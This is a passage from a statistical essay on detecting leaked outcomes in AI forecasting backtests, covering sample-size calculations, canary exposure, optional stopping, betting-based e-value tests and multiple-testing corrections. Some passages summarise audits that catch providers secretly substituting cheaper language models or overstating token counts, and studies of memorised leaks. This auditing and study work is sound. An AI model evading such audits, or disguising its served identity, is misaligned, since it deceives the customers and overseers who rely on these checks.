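Krishnamoorthy and Peng derive the formula in a similar way in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*. NIST's *Sample sizes required* applies it to a factory where 10% of the items are defective. A manager who wants a 90% chance of noticing a rise to 20%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has to inspect 102 items.

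For a fair coin and a small leak, both square roots are close to 1/2, and the formula shrinks to

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / 4δ² ≈ 1.55/δ².

| Excess hit rate δ | Hit rate | Flips at 5% false alarms, 80% power | Flips at 1% false alarms, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 155 | 325 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 620 | 1,300 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 3,900 | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 15,500 | 32,500 |
| 0.005 | 50.5% | 62,000 | 130,000 |

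Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many flips, because the chance variation in the hit rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips.

The stricter standard in the last column roughly doubles the number of flips needed. Correcting for testing many models also lowers α, which raises the number further. A two-sided test needs about 27% more events than a one-sided test. For example, telling a hit rate of 70% from 60% takes 143 events with a one-sided test and 181 with a two-sided test, according to Krishnamoorthy and Peng's exact tables.

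The formula's answers are slightly off because it treats a count as a smooth bell curve. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) instead uses exact binomial probabilities to find sample sizes for small medical trials. Its tables require 158 events to tell 60% from 50%, with an alarm at 90 hits, and 618 events to tell 55% from 50%, with an alarm at 330. The unrounded formula gives 153 and 617. NIST also cites a recommended correction that adds 1/δ to the result. In the factory example, this gives 112 items, close to A'Hern's exact 109, but for the coins it gives 163 and 637, which are too high.

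Adding a flip can lower a test's power. With 158 flips, the test detects a guesser with a true hit rate of 60% about 80.5% of the time. With 159 flips, 90 hits are no longer significant, so the threshold rises to 91 and the power drops to about 78.6%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng therefore advise starting with a small n and increasing it until the test first reaches the required power.

### From leaks to hit rates

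In the simplest model of leakage, the forecaster knows a share λ of the outcomes, the *leak fraction*, and guesses the rest. The hit rate is then

p₁ = λ + (1 − λ)p₀ = p₀ + λ(1 − p₀),

so δ = λ(1 − p₀). On coins, δ is only λ/2, because the forecaster would have guessed half of the leaked outcomes anyway. A 10% leak therefore takes about 620 flips to detect, and a 1% leak about 62,000.

A faint hint about every coin, right 50.5% of the time, produces the same hit rate as full knowledge of 1% of the coins. Detecting either one from the hit count takes about 62,000 flips, but full knowledge of a few coins can be detected with far fewer if the stated probabilities show which coins are known. Suppose the forecaster gives the 1% of outcomes it knows a probability of 0.99 and answers 0.5 on all the others, and the tester has decided in advance to count only the confident answers. The chance of getting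 five of these right in a row by luck is 1 in 32, so five known coins are enough for an alarm at the 5% level. About 670 flips give an 80% chance that the forecaster knows at least five. Halving the leak size λ doubles the number of flips this test needs, compared with a fourfold increase for the hit count. With the faint hint, no answer deserves more weight than another, so the test still needs 62,000 flips.

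The leaks that researchers have measured look more like knowledge of some events than a faint hint about all of them. Gao and colleagues tested whether their model's memory of whether a share price rose or fell, recalled without any news, predicted the next day's stock returns. It did (the estimate was 3.5 times its standard error), and all of the predictive power came from the companies and dates for which the model gave a high probability of knowing the answer.

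Zhang and Stadie found similar unevenness when they planted a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. Where the documents appeared 64 times, the leak improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. They conclude that audits should not measure an average leakage rate, but the average is still a usable starting point for planning a test on coins, because all fair coins are equally hard to predict.

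### Events with many outcomes

A tester can use far fewer events by replacing coins with draws that have more possible outcomes, provided that the forecaster must name the outcome. The numbers below are for a 1% leak, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. All but the first come from binomial or closely matching probabilities rather than the formula.

| Possible outcomes | Events needed | Hits expected by luck | Extra hits from the leak | Information per event |
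|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62,000 | 31,000 | 310 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 7,100 | 710 | 64 | 0.00044 |
| 100 | 910 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 272 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 159 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.037 |

With coin flips, the tester has to detect 310 extra hits on top of the 31,000 expected by chance, a number that varies with a standard deviation of about 125. With a hundred possible outcomes, the alarm is at 15 hits, where chance would give about nine. With a thousand outcomes, chance hits are so rare that two hits in 272 events are enough for an alarm, and with ten thousand, one hit is enough.

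For a small leak, putting p₀ = 1/K and δ = λ(1 − 1/K) into the formula gives

n ≈ 6.2 / ((K − 1)λ²),

where K is the number of possible outcomes. One event with K outcomes does the work of K − 1 coins. This holds only while K is well below 1/λ, so that lucky hits outnumber leaked ones. Beyond that point, the tester is mostly waiting for a leaked outcome to turn up. Even if lucky hits were impossible, a forecaster who knows 1% of the outcomes would need 161 events to have an 80% chance of at least one hit, so going from ten thousand outcomes to a million gains nothing.

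The normal approximation is also inaccurate here. For events with a thousand possible outcomes, it gives a sample size of 196, but a test that raises an alarm at two hits has a power of only 64% with that many events.

Information theory also helps explain the gain. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that for moderate error targets, the number of samples needed to tell two known distributions apart is the initial uncertainty about which one is true divided by the information each sample provides, up to a constant factor. The last column of the table uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p₁‖p₀) between the hit rates with and without the leak. Multiplying this divergence by the number of events gives between about 3 and 6 in every row, although the number of events falls by a factor of nearly 400. The tester therefore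 needs a roughly fixed amount of information, and can get it from fewer events when there are more possible outcomes, because a hit among a thousand outcomes provides far more information than a hit on a coin flip.

Pensia and colleagues also give an example that resembles the bottom of the table, in which one source never produces a success and the other produces one with a small probability ε. Someone who starts out thinking the second source is unlikely needs about 1/ε samples, because a single success rules out the first. Someone who starts out almost certain of the second source needs a run of failures that is longer by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the initial odds before abandoning it. With enough possible outcomes, one hit can establish a leak, but a tester who strongly expects a leak needs many more misses to conclude that there isn't one.

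### When the leak reveals only part of the outcome

The gain disappears if the question doesn't require the forecaster to name the outcome. If the question is "Was the number 417?", a forecaster who always says "no" is right 99.9% of the time, so a leak can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

It also disappears if the leak is incomplete. Suppose each event is a random four-digit code, and the forecaster learns only the first digit of 1% of the codes. For those codes, the chance of naming all four digits rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which barely changes the total number of matches. A test that counts only complete matches would need 7.9 million events. Counting first-digit matches instead would reduce this to about 7,100, but a tester seldom knows in advance which part of an outcome will leak.

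Researchers who study what language models memorize have a measure that covers both cases. They plant *canaries*, training records that contain random secrets, and later test whether the trained model gives the secrets away. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used canaries such as "The random number is 281265017" and ranked the true number among all the numbers that could have been in its place, in order of the probability that the model gave them. If the true one has rank r among N candidates, its *exposure* is

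log₂N − log₂r.

Without a leak, the true candidate is equally likely to have any rank. It is in the top half of the list half the time, so the median exposure is 1. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ranked all 10,000 four-digit codes, so the maximum exposure was 13.3. They used a ranking because it can reveal a slight preference for the true code even when the model never writes it.

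A tester can add up the exposures over all events and compare the total with its distribution under random ranks. For a leak that affects 1% of the codes, the approximate numbers of events are:

| What leaks | Count complete matches | Count first-digit matches | Add up exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 159 | 7,100 | 1,100 |
| The first digit only | 7.9 million | 7,100 | 12,000 |

The last row is for a forecaster that ranks every code with the right first digit above the others. If the whole code leaks, adding up exposures requires about seven times as many events as counting complete matches, but it still works when only one digit leaks, so it is the safer choice for a tester who can obtain the model's probabilities for every candidate. A tester who sees only the answers can score each digit separately and divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the four tests.

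Reducing each answer to a hit or a miss loses little information if the split is chosen well. Pensia and colleagues prove that a well-chosen split into two categories raises the number of samples needed by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that number. But choosing the split well requires knowing what the leak looks like, and in the lower row of the table a poor choice multiplies the number of samples needed by more than a thousand.

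### What size of leak to plan for

All of these numbers start from an assumed leak fraction. Published measurements offer some guidance, and they suggest very different sizes for different routes.

Web search can leak later information on many questions, even when results are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, rate each page for leakage. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring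 grades.

They then had the same model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244). With the strongly leaking pages, it was 0.108. This drop isn't a fair estimate for a whole backtest, because all 93 questions were chosen for having an answer-revealing page. The leaky condition also left out the clean pages, about 74 per question, so the model didn't have to find the revealing pages among them.

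A forecaster who knew 55% of the outcomes outright, but otherwise forecast as before, would show the same proportional drop. If 41% of all questions leak to this extent and the rest don't leak at all, the overall leak fraction is about 23%, which about 120 coin flips would detect. This figure is rough because it leaves out questions that had strong evidence but no revealing page, and it assumes that coin flips leak as readily as ordinary questions, which is doubtful.

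One of the routes that El Lahib and colleagues describe, inference from an omission, can't reveal a fair coin flip. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one. A missing report about a coin toss favours neither side. Other routes could reveal a published toss, such as a page that its owner keeps updating or a sidebar of recent headlines on an old article. Control events should also cover the same dates as the questions they stand in for, because 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, against 27% for 2025.

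Leaks through memory can be much smaller. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with the two copies, one document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. On coin flips, knowing a share λ of the outcomes lowers the expected Brier score by λ/4, so an improvement of 0.01 corresponds to a 4% leak. Detecting a leak of that size with a hit count takes about 3,900 flips, or about 170 if the model is confident only about the coins it knows.

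Zhang and Stadie's methods for real backtests could reliably detect only effects of 0.05 to 0.11 on their forecasting questions, depending on the model. If we again assume that coin flips leak as readily as ordinary questions, the same conversion implies that 158 flips are enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.05.

The conversion also assumes that the forecaster knows some outcomes completely and others not at all. If leaked information instead moves every forecast halfway towards the truth, the error halves and the Brier score, which squares the error, falls by 75%. For coin flips, every forecast would then move from 1/2 towards the correct side, so the hit rate would be 100%, however small the move. The same improvement in the Brier score can therefore correspond to very different hit rates.

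The amount of leaked text alone also does not determine how strong a trace it leaves in a model. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on canaries that each appeared between two and 64 times, and those that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure. But when every canary in the training data appeared only twice, exposure stayed at chance level. They also found that a rare canary placed very late in training could leave a stronger trace than a more frequent one placed earlier.

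Because the likely size of a leak is so uncertain, it seems better to plan the test to detect the smallest leak that would change a conclusion. If two models in a ranking differ by 0.01 in Brier score, a leak that improves one model's score by 0.01 could reverse their order, and a test that counts hits on 200 flips is far too small to rule out such a leak.

### Small tests and failed replications

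The problems caused by ignoring statistical power are easiest to see in telepathy research, which has used this kind of test for decades. In a *ganzfeld* experiment, a "receiver" sits in a soundproofed room with halved ping-pong balls over their eyes and white noise playing through headphones. The receiver describes a picture or film clip that a "sender" is viewing elsewhere, then tries to pick it out from four candidates. Because the experimenters choose the target at random, the chance of a hit is 25% unless information about the target reaches the receiver, whether by telepathy or by more ordinary means.

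Utts (1991), in *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology*, calculated the power of such studies. The median study had 28 sessions, and a study of that size needs 12 hits to reach significance. If the true hit rate were 33%, it would average about nine hits and have a power of only 18.1%. Utts calculated that 95% power would require 345 sessions, which matches the result from the formula above. For 80% power, the formula gives about 192 sessions.

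Critics nevertheless judged the field by whether consecutive studies succeeded. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel wanted a result at the 1% level, followed by two more sets of trials that confirmed it at the same level. If the true hit rate were 33%, three studies of 28 sessions each would all succeed only 0.6% of the time, even at the more lenient 5% level. The three studies would need about 450 sessions each to have an 80% chance of meeting Hansel's standard.

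Utts put a similar case to the audience at a university seminar. Professor A runs two experiments of 100 trials each, with a 25% hit rate expected by chance, and gets 33 and 36 hits, both significant. Professor B teaches small classes and spreads 200 trials over ten studies. About 20 people thought that A had demonstrated his theory, and one thought that B had. But B had 71 hits in total and A had 69, so B's combined p-value was lower (0.0006 against 0.0017).

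The real studies showed a similar pattern. Of 24 ganzfeld studies with a 25% chance of a hit, 13 were not significant. Together, these 13 had 106 hits in 367 trials, or 29%, with a p-value of 0.0485. Pooling only the nonsignificant studies biases the hit rate downwards, so the evidence in all 24 studies was stronger than this figure suggests.

Low power can make a true effect look unreplicable, but it isn't evidence that the effect is true, and it doesn't fit the ganzfeld record particularly well. Eleven of the 24 studies (46%) were significant, whereas with a hit rate of 33%, only about 18% of 28-session studies would be. Larger studies can explain some of the excess. Ray Hyman, the field's best-known critic, pointed to unpublished failures and to the choice among several ways of scoring the same sessions. In his simulation, that choice could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 22%. He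 estimated that a study without the three flaws he considered most important would have a hit rate of 27%. The psychometrician David Saunders dismissed the analysis behind that estimate as meaningless, but if the estimate were right, a study would need nearly 3,000 sessions for 80% power.

Small studies also overstate the effects they find. A study of 28 sessions needs at least 12 hits to be significant, which is a hit rate of 43%, so every significant study of that size would overstate a true rate of 33%.

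The same would happen to testers looking for a small leak with coins. Suppose ten testers each give a forecaster 200 fresh flips, and the forecaster knows 4% of the outcomes but is no more confident about those than about the rest. Each tester has about an 11% chance of reaching the required 113 hits, so on average about one of the ten reports leakage. A tester who does will estimate a leak fraction of at least 13%, more than three times the true value, and the next tester will probably fail to confirm it. Pooling all 2,000 flips would raise the power to about 54%, still well below the power of a test with 3,900 flips.

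## Testing while the results come in

The tests described so far keep their false-alarm rates only if the tester fixes the number of events in advance and calculates the p-value once. But a tester who needs 3,900 flips will want to look at the results early, especially if a company charges for every answer from its model. If the hit count is already significant after 500 flips, stopping there would save paying for the other 3,400. Statisticians call stopping at the first significant result *optional stopping*. It raises the false-alarm rate because each look at the results is another chance to find a significant result by luck.

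Suppose a tester checks after 20 flips and again after 40, using the usual thresholds of 15 and 26 hits. Without leakage, the first check gives a false alarm 2.1% of the time, and the second, on its own, 4.0%. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5.1%, which is over the 5% limit even though each check is under it.

More checks raise the false-alarm rate much further. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) uses simulation to repeat a calculation that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969. The tester applies a two-sided 5% test to a fair coin after every flip and stops at the first significant result. The false-alarm rate is about 6% if the tester gives up after 10 flips, 17% after 50, 23% after 100 and 26% after 150. A tester who never gave up would eventually get a significant result from any fair coin.

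Checking less often helps only partly. McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40%. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains that the rate rises more slowly with repeated checks because each one includes the data from earlier checks.

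Optional stopping is old and common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about it to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

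### Forecasts as bets

There is a test that allows the tester to look after every event. It treats each forecast as a bet against chance. The forecaster starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every event, and the wealth is then multiplied by

q(outcome) / p₀(outcome),

the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by its chance probability. On a fair coin, a forecast of 0.9 for heads multiplies the wealth by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the coin lands heads and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it lands tails. A forecast of 0.5 leaves the wealth unchanged. The forecaster doesn't need to know about the bets, because the tester can work them out from the stated probabilities.

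The statistician Glenn Shafer proposed this way of measuring evidence in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), an early version of his 2021 paper *Testing by betting*. If someone claims certain probabilities are right, you can challenge the claim by betting at the odds they imply. The factor by which you multiply your money measures the evidence against the claim.

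Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each event adds ln q(outcome) − ln p₀(outcome), so the logarithm of the wealth is the forecaster's total log-score gain over someone who always answers p₀. This gain includes a penalty for departing from p₀, which the earlier test statistic T removed but which still reduces the bettor's wealth.

Without leakage, the bets are fair. An event with chance p₀ multiplies the wealth on average by

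p₀ × q/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

This holds whatever q is and whatever happened on earlier events, so the expected wealth after each event equals the wealth before it. A process with this property is a *martingale*. Because the wealth started at 1, its expected value is always 1.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a bettor is unlikely ever to become rich. *Ville's inequality* states that if the wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and has fair bets, then for any α between 0 and 1,

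P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the forecaster stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Stopping doesn't make the bets unfair, so the expected wealth after any number of events is still 1. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 20 if the forecaster has stopped, so the expected wealth is at least 20 times the probability of having stopped. That probability is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test continues.

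The tester can therefore raise a valid alarm at the 5% level as soon as her wealth reaches 20, however often she looks and whatever makes her stop. An alarm at the 1% level requires a wealth of 100. Her wealth when she stops is an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so large values count against that hypothesis. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth reached so far gives a p-value.

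In practice, the forecast has to be fixed before anyone compares it with the outcome, although the draw may have taken place years ago. The tester also has to set p₀ to the chance given all earlier results. Suppose a list contains one head and one tail in random order, and a forecaster without a leak gives heads a probability of 0.9 and then 0.1. If the tester uses p₀ = 1/2 both times, the final wealth is 3.24 or 0.04. The average is 1.64 instead of the 1 that fair bets would give. The second result is certain once the first is known, so its p₀ should be 1 or 0.

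### A leak on one coin in twenty

Consider again the model that knows something about 5% of the coins, where it gives one side 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. On the others it now answers exactly 0.5, which leaves its wealth unchanged. The average gain in log wealth per coin is

0.05 × (0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.0184.

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so at this rate the wealth reaches 20 after about 163 coins. The actual average is about 183, because the wealth moves in jumps. Five right answers in a row bring it to 18.9, just short of an alarm, and a sixth brings it to 34. The jumps also make the test conservative. If the model's confident answers were guesses, the wealth would reach 20 only about 3.5% of the time.

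The re-randomization test has slightly more power at a fixed size. With 200 coins, it detects this model about 77% of the time, while the betting test's wealth reaches 20 about 69% of the time. Allowing up to 250 coins raises the betting test's power to 81%, and if the leak is real, the test uses only about 160 coins on average because most alarms come early. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports the same pattern in simulations of a different problem. The tests that allowed stopping at any time needed a larger maximum sample than fixed tests, but their average sample was no larger and sometimes smaller.

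If there is no leak, the tester saves nothing. For example, the wealth of a model that always answers 0.5 stays at 1, so she buys all 250 answers.

Events with many outcomes can end a test much sooner. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to one of the 256 equally likely endings of the Beacon's number and that ending comes up, the wealth is multiplied by 25.6, which is enough for an alarm after one event.

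### Overconfident forecasters go broke

The forecaster with the weak tip has a leak on every coin, but gives the tipped side 0.9 when the tip is right only 60% of the time. Betting on these forecasts loses nearly everything. After 20 flips with 12 right, the remaining fraction of the starting wealth is 1.8¹² × 0.2⁸ = 0.003. Log wealth changes by an average of 0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.29 per flip, so a typical run loses about a quarter of its wealth per flip.

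The *expected* wealth, however, grows by 16% per flip, since 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16. A few very lucky runs end with enormous wealth and pull up the average, while almost all the others lose nearly everything. Shafer and others therefore judge a bet by the expected logarithm of the wealth, which describes a typical long run.

A single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 permanently ends the betting, just as it makes the log loss infinite. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

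The remedy is to shrink each forecast towards p₀ before betting. Instead of q, the tester bets on

p₀ + c(q − p₀),

where c is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. This is the same as betting only a share c of the wealth on the original forecast and keeping the rest in reserve. It has the following effect on the forecaster with the weak tip:

| Share bet (c) | Probability used for the tipped side | Average gain in log wealth per flip | Flips to reach 20 at this rate |
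|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.291 | Loses |
| 1/2 | 0.7 | −0.002 | Loses slowly |
| 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 149 |
| 1/10 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 234 |

The best bet uses the true probability of 0.6. Betting too little slows growth, and betting more than about twice the true edge turns growth into a loss. The Brier score has the same limit.

The tester doesn't know the edge, and she can't choose c after seeing which value would have worked best. But she can divide the starting wealth equally among the four values in the table and let each part grow separately. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the total wealth still gives a valid test. If the other parts contributed nothing, the part with c = 1/4 would have to grow 80-fold to bring the total to 20, which takes about 218 flips at its average rate. Dividing the wealth therefore adds at most about 70 flips in this case. She can also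 adjust c during the test, using only the results of earlier events.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use a similar remedy to compare two forecasters on ordinary questions. In their simulations, betting on the challenger's own probabilities had clearly less power than betting on a mixture of the two forecasts. In their test on rain forecasts, they weighted the challenger 75% and its rival 25%.

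Their null hypothesis is that the rival's forecast p scores at least as well as the challenger's forecast q, which can be true even if p is wrong. With the Brier score, the bet has to divide by the midpoint (p + q)/2 instead of p. If the bet uses the challenger's forecast, a right answer with a forecast of 0.9 against 0.5 then multiplies the wealth by at most 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. On a control event, the chance is known to be 0.5, so the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Control events therefore allow larger bets and also supply the baseline.

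A bet can also fail because it anticipates the wrong kind of deviation. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) uses betting to check whether a company is secretly replacing an advertised language model with a cheaper one. The auditor asks for random digits, colours and coin flips, and compares the replies with those of a local copy of the advertised model. If the auditor had prepared the bet for a particular substitute, but the company had instead changed the advertised model to favour its likeliest replies more strongly, the wealth tended to shrink and the test never raised an alarm. The general rule is that

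average gain in log wealth = D(truth‖null) − D(truth‖bet),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The wealth grows only if the bet is closer to the truth than the null hypothesis is. For the forecaster with the weak tip, the truth is 0.6, the null hypothesis 0.5 and the bet 0.9, which gives 0.02 − 0.31 = −0.29, as before.

Low wealth is therefore poor evidence that nothing has leaked. Shafer says of bets in general that a loss may mean that the null hypothesis is right or that the next tester should try a different bet.

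### Wald's test

Wald's (1945) *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* had already introduced a test that stops when the evidence is strong enough. This test, the *sequential probability ratio test*, compares two exact hypotheses, such as hit rates of 50% and 60%. After each event, the tester updates the likelihood ratio of the second hypothesis to the first. This ratio is also the wealth of a bettor who gives every guess a 60% chance of being right.

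Wald's test has two boundaries. Suppose the tester wants a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The test should then end at the upper boundary 80% of the time if there is a leak and 5% of the time if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio at that boundary should be about 0.80/0.05 = 16. The same reasoning gives a ratio of about 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 at the lower boundary, where the tester accepts the null hypothesis. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the betting test is Wald's test without a lower boundary.

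Here are three ways to test for a hit rate of 60% with a 5% false-alarm rate. The averages for the two sequential tests ignore the small overshoot at the boundaries.

| Test | Power | Average flips with a leak | Average flips without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of flips | 80% | 158 | 158 |
| Wald's test | 80% | 95 | 66 |
| Betting at 0.6 until the wealth is 20 | 100% | 149 | No natural end |

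Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, under either hypothesis. It needs far fewer than a fixed-size test because the tester stops early when the results are clear. However, some runs take much longer than average, so a tester who can collect only a limited number of observations may not reach a decision.

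The proof also applies only to the two hypotheses in the test. If the true hit rate is 55%, the likelihood ratio drifts neither up nor down, and Wald's test reports a leak only about 36% of the time. The fixed test with 158 flips reports one 34% of the time. Both rates are low because the tester planned for a larger leak.

The betting test's 100% power depends on unlimited flips and a bet that grows. Ramdas and colleagues explain that Wald's test requires the tester to set the stopping rule beforehand, while a bettor can stop or continue for any reason. If funding runs out halfway, a bettor can still report the wealth reached so far, but someone using Wald's test has no result with the planned error rates.

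### A few planned looks

Medical researchers usually choose a compromise called a *group sequential design*. They decide in advance how often they will look, and set a stricter threshold for each look so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. For the tester with 20 and then 40 flips, raising the second threshold from 26 to 27 hits is enough: the overall rate falls from 5.1% to 3.4%. For ten looks, McPherson calculated that a limit of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall rate at 5%. (A large replication of a precognition experiment, described later, used three planned looks.)

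A test with planned looks has more power than a betting test if the tester keeps to the plan. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials that compared two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, with 20 looks and a false-alarm limit of 2.5%. Unadjusted p-values and an unadjusted Bayesian rule raised false alarms in 13–15% of trials. Among the valid methods, the planned thresholds had a power of 86.1% and the betting test 72.3%, and both needed about 140 patients per treatment on average. When the researchers monitored the trial continuously, the betting test had more power.

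### When to fix the size and when to bet

If the tester can easily collect all the control events in one afternoon, a fixed test is the better choice. It is easy to explain, its sample size is known beforehand, and it has more power at that size. It also tolerates overconfidence much better. The hit count detects the forecaster with the weak tip without requiring the tester to decide how far to shrink the forecasts.

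Testing by betting can lose considerable power on real data. When Henzi and Ziegel compared two statistical methods for five-day rain forecasts at Brussels airport, a conventional test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in favour of one method, but the e-value was only 17, below the threshold of 20. Part of the difference arises because forecasts made five days ahead overlap, and Henzi and Ziegel's way of combining e-values from such forecasts reduces power.

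Some statisticians also object that the choice of bet is arbitrary. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, asks for real examples in which a study's goals justify one betting score over the countless mathematical alternatives. I think this objection is weaker for control events than for most research, because the forecaster's own probabilities determine the bet and the random draw determines the null hypothesis. The tester chooses only how much to shrink the forecasts, and she can settle that in advance.

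Betting is more useful when events arrive slowly, when answers are expensive, or when somebody may want to continue the test later. Shafer observes that an ordinary 5% test is also a bet, in which the tester stakes everything, receives 20 times the stake if the result is significant, and otherwise loses it all. A tester who ends with a p-value of 0.06 has therefore lost everything, and adding another hundred flips to the same test would be optional stopping.

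A betting test that ends with a wealth of 8 has also failed to raise an alarm, but its evidence is still usable. A second tester can start from 8 with fresh events and needs to multiply that wealth by only 2.5 to raise an alarm. This is valid even if she decided to continue because the first result looked promising. The ten testers with 200 flips each in the earlier example could multiply their results in this way instead of each starting again. Multiplying requires fresh draws, so results from many models answering the same questions must be combined differently.

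Auditors of language models now use both designs. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), the auditor bets after each reply that a provider is overstating the number of tokens, the unit by which customers pay. Zhang, Zhang and Qin, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), instead fix the number of queries in advance. They ask for random numbers or strings, first running a pilot on known models to calculate how many replies they need from the suspected service. When a service sent 30% of requests to a substitute model, their test detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough to qualify.

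A tester who uses betting can still cheat by trying twenty strategies on the same results and reporting only the one that won the most, just as she could by reporting the best of twenty p-values. Ramdas and colleagues call the betting version "e-hacking". The tester should therefore record the forecasts, the chance probabilities and the rule for shrinking before the first result, but she can leave the stopping time open.

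## Testing many models on the same events

A tester who gives the same honest test to twenty models ends up with a best p-value out of twenty without any cheating. If none of the models has a leak, their results are independent and each test has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

This is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests made. (With 200 coin flips and an alarm at 113 hits, each test's true rate is 3.8%, and the figure for twenty models drops to 54%.)

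The top score is misleading for the same reason. Among 100 models that guess independently on 200 coins, the best one should get about 118 right, or 59%. For a single model, that score would have a p-value below 0.01. Palatucci and Carlson (2008), in *On the Chance Accuracies of Large Collections of Classifiers*, derived an exact formula for M guessers and N events:

expected best accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σ P(one guesser makes more than i errors)ᴹ,

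where i runs from 0 to N − 1. The best guesser makes more than i errors only if all M guessers do, which explains the power of M, and adding up these probabilities gives the best guesser's expected number of errors. In their example, 200 people in an office pool pick the winners of 20 football games by flipping coins, and the best of them can expect to get 80% right. More events shrink the effect. The best of 100 guessers gets about 77% on 20 coins, but only 53% on 2,000.

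Palatucci and Carlson call this expected best score a natural threshold for significance. It would be a poor threshold for a leak test, because the best guesser often reaches it by chance. With 100 guessers and 200 coins, at least one guesser scores 118 or more about half the time. Palatucci and Carlson were choosing useful measurements from about 80,000 per person in a brain-scan study, and they lowered the threshold because they found it too strict for that purpose. Choosing a useless measurement does little harm in such a study, whereas any alarm in a leak test amounts to an accusation.

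### Three corrections on one list

Suppose someone tests eight models and sorts them by p-value. The other columns show the p-value limits under three common corrections at an error rate of 5%.

| Model | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.019 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
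| D | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| E | 0.040 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 |
| F | 0.21 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 0.48 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.04375 |
| H | 0.83 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without any correction, the tester would accuse A, B, C, D and E.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, m. Here the limit is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and only A's p-value is below it. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the eight tests is at most 8 × 0.00625 = 0.05. This is true however the results depend on each other. To decide whether any model leaks, the tester only needs to compare the smallest p-value with this limit.

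For the question "which models leak?", Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to catch more models at the same family-wise error rate:

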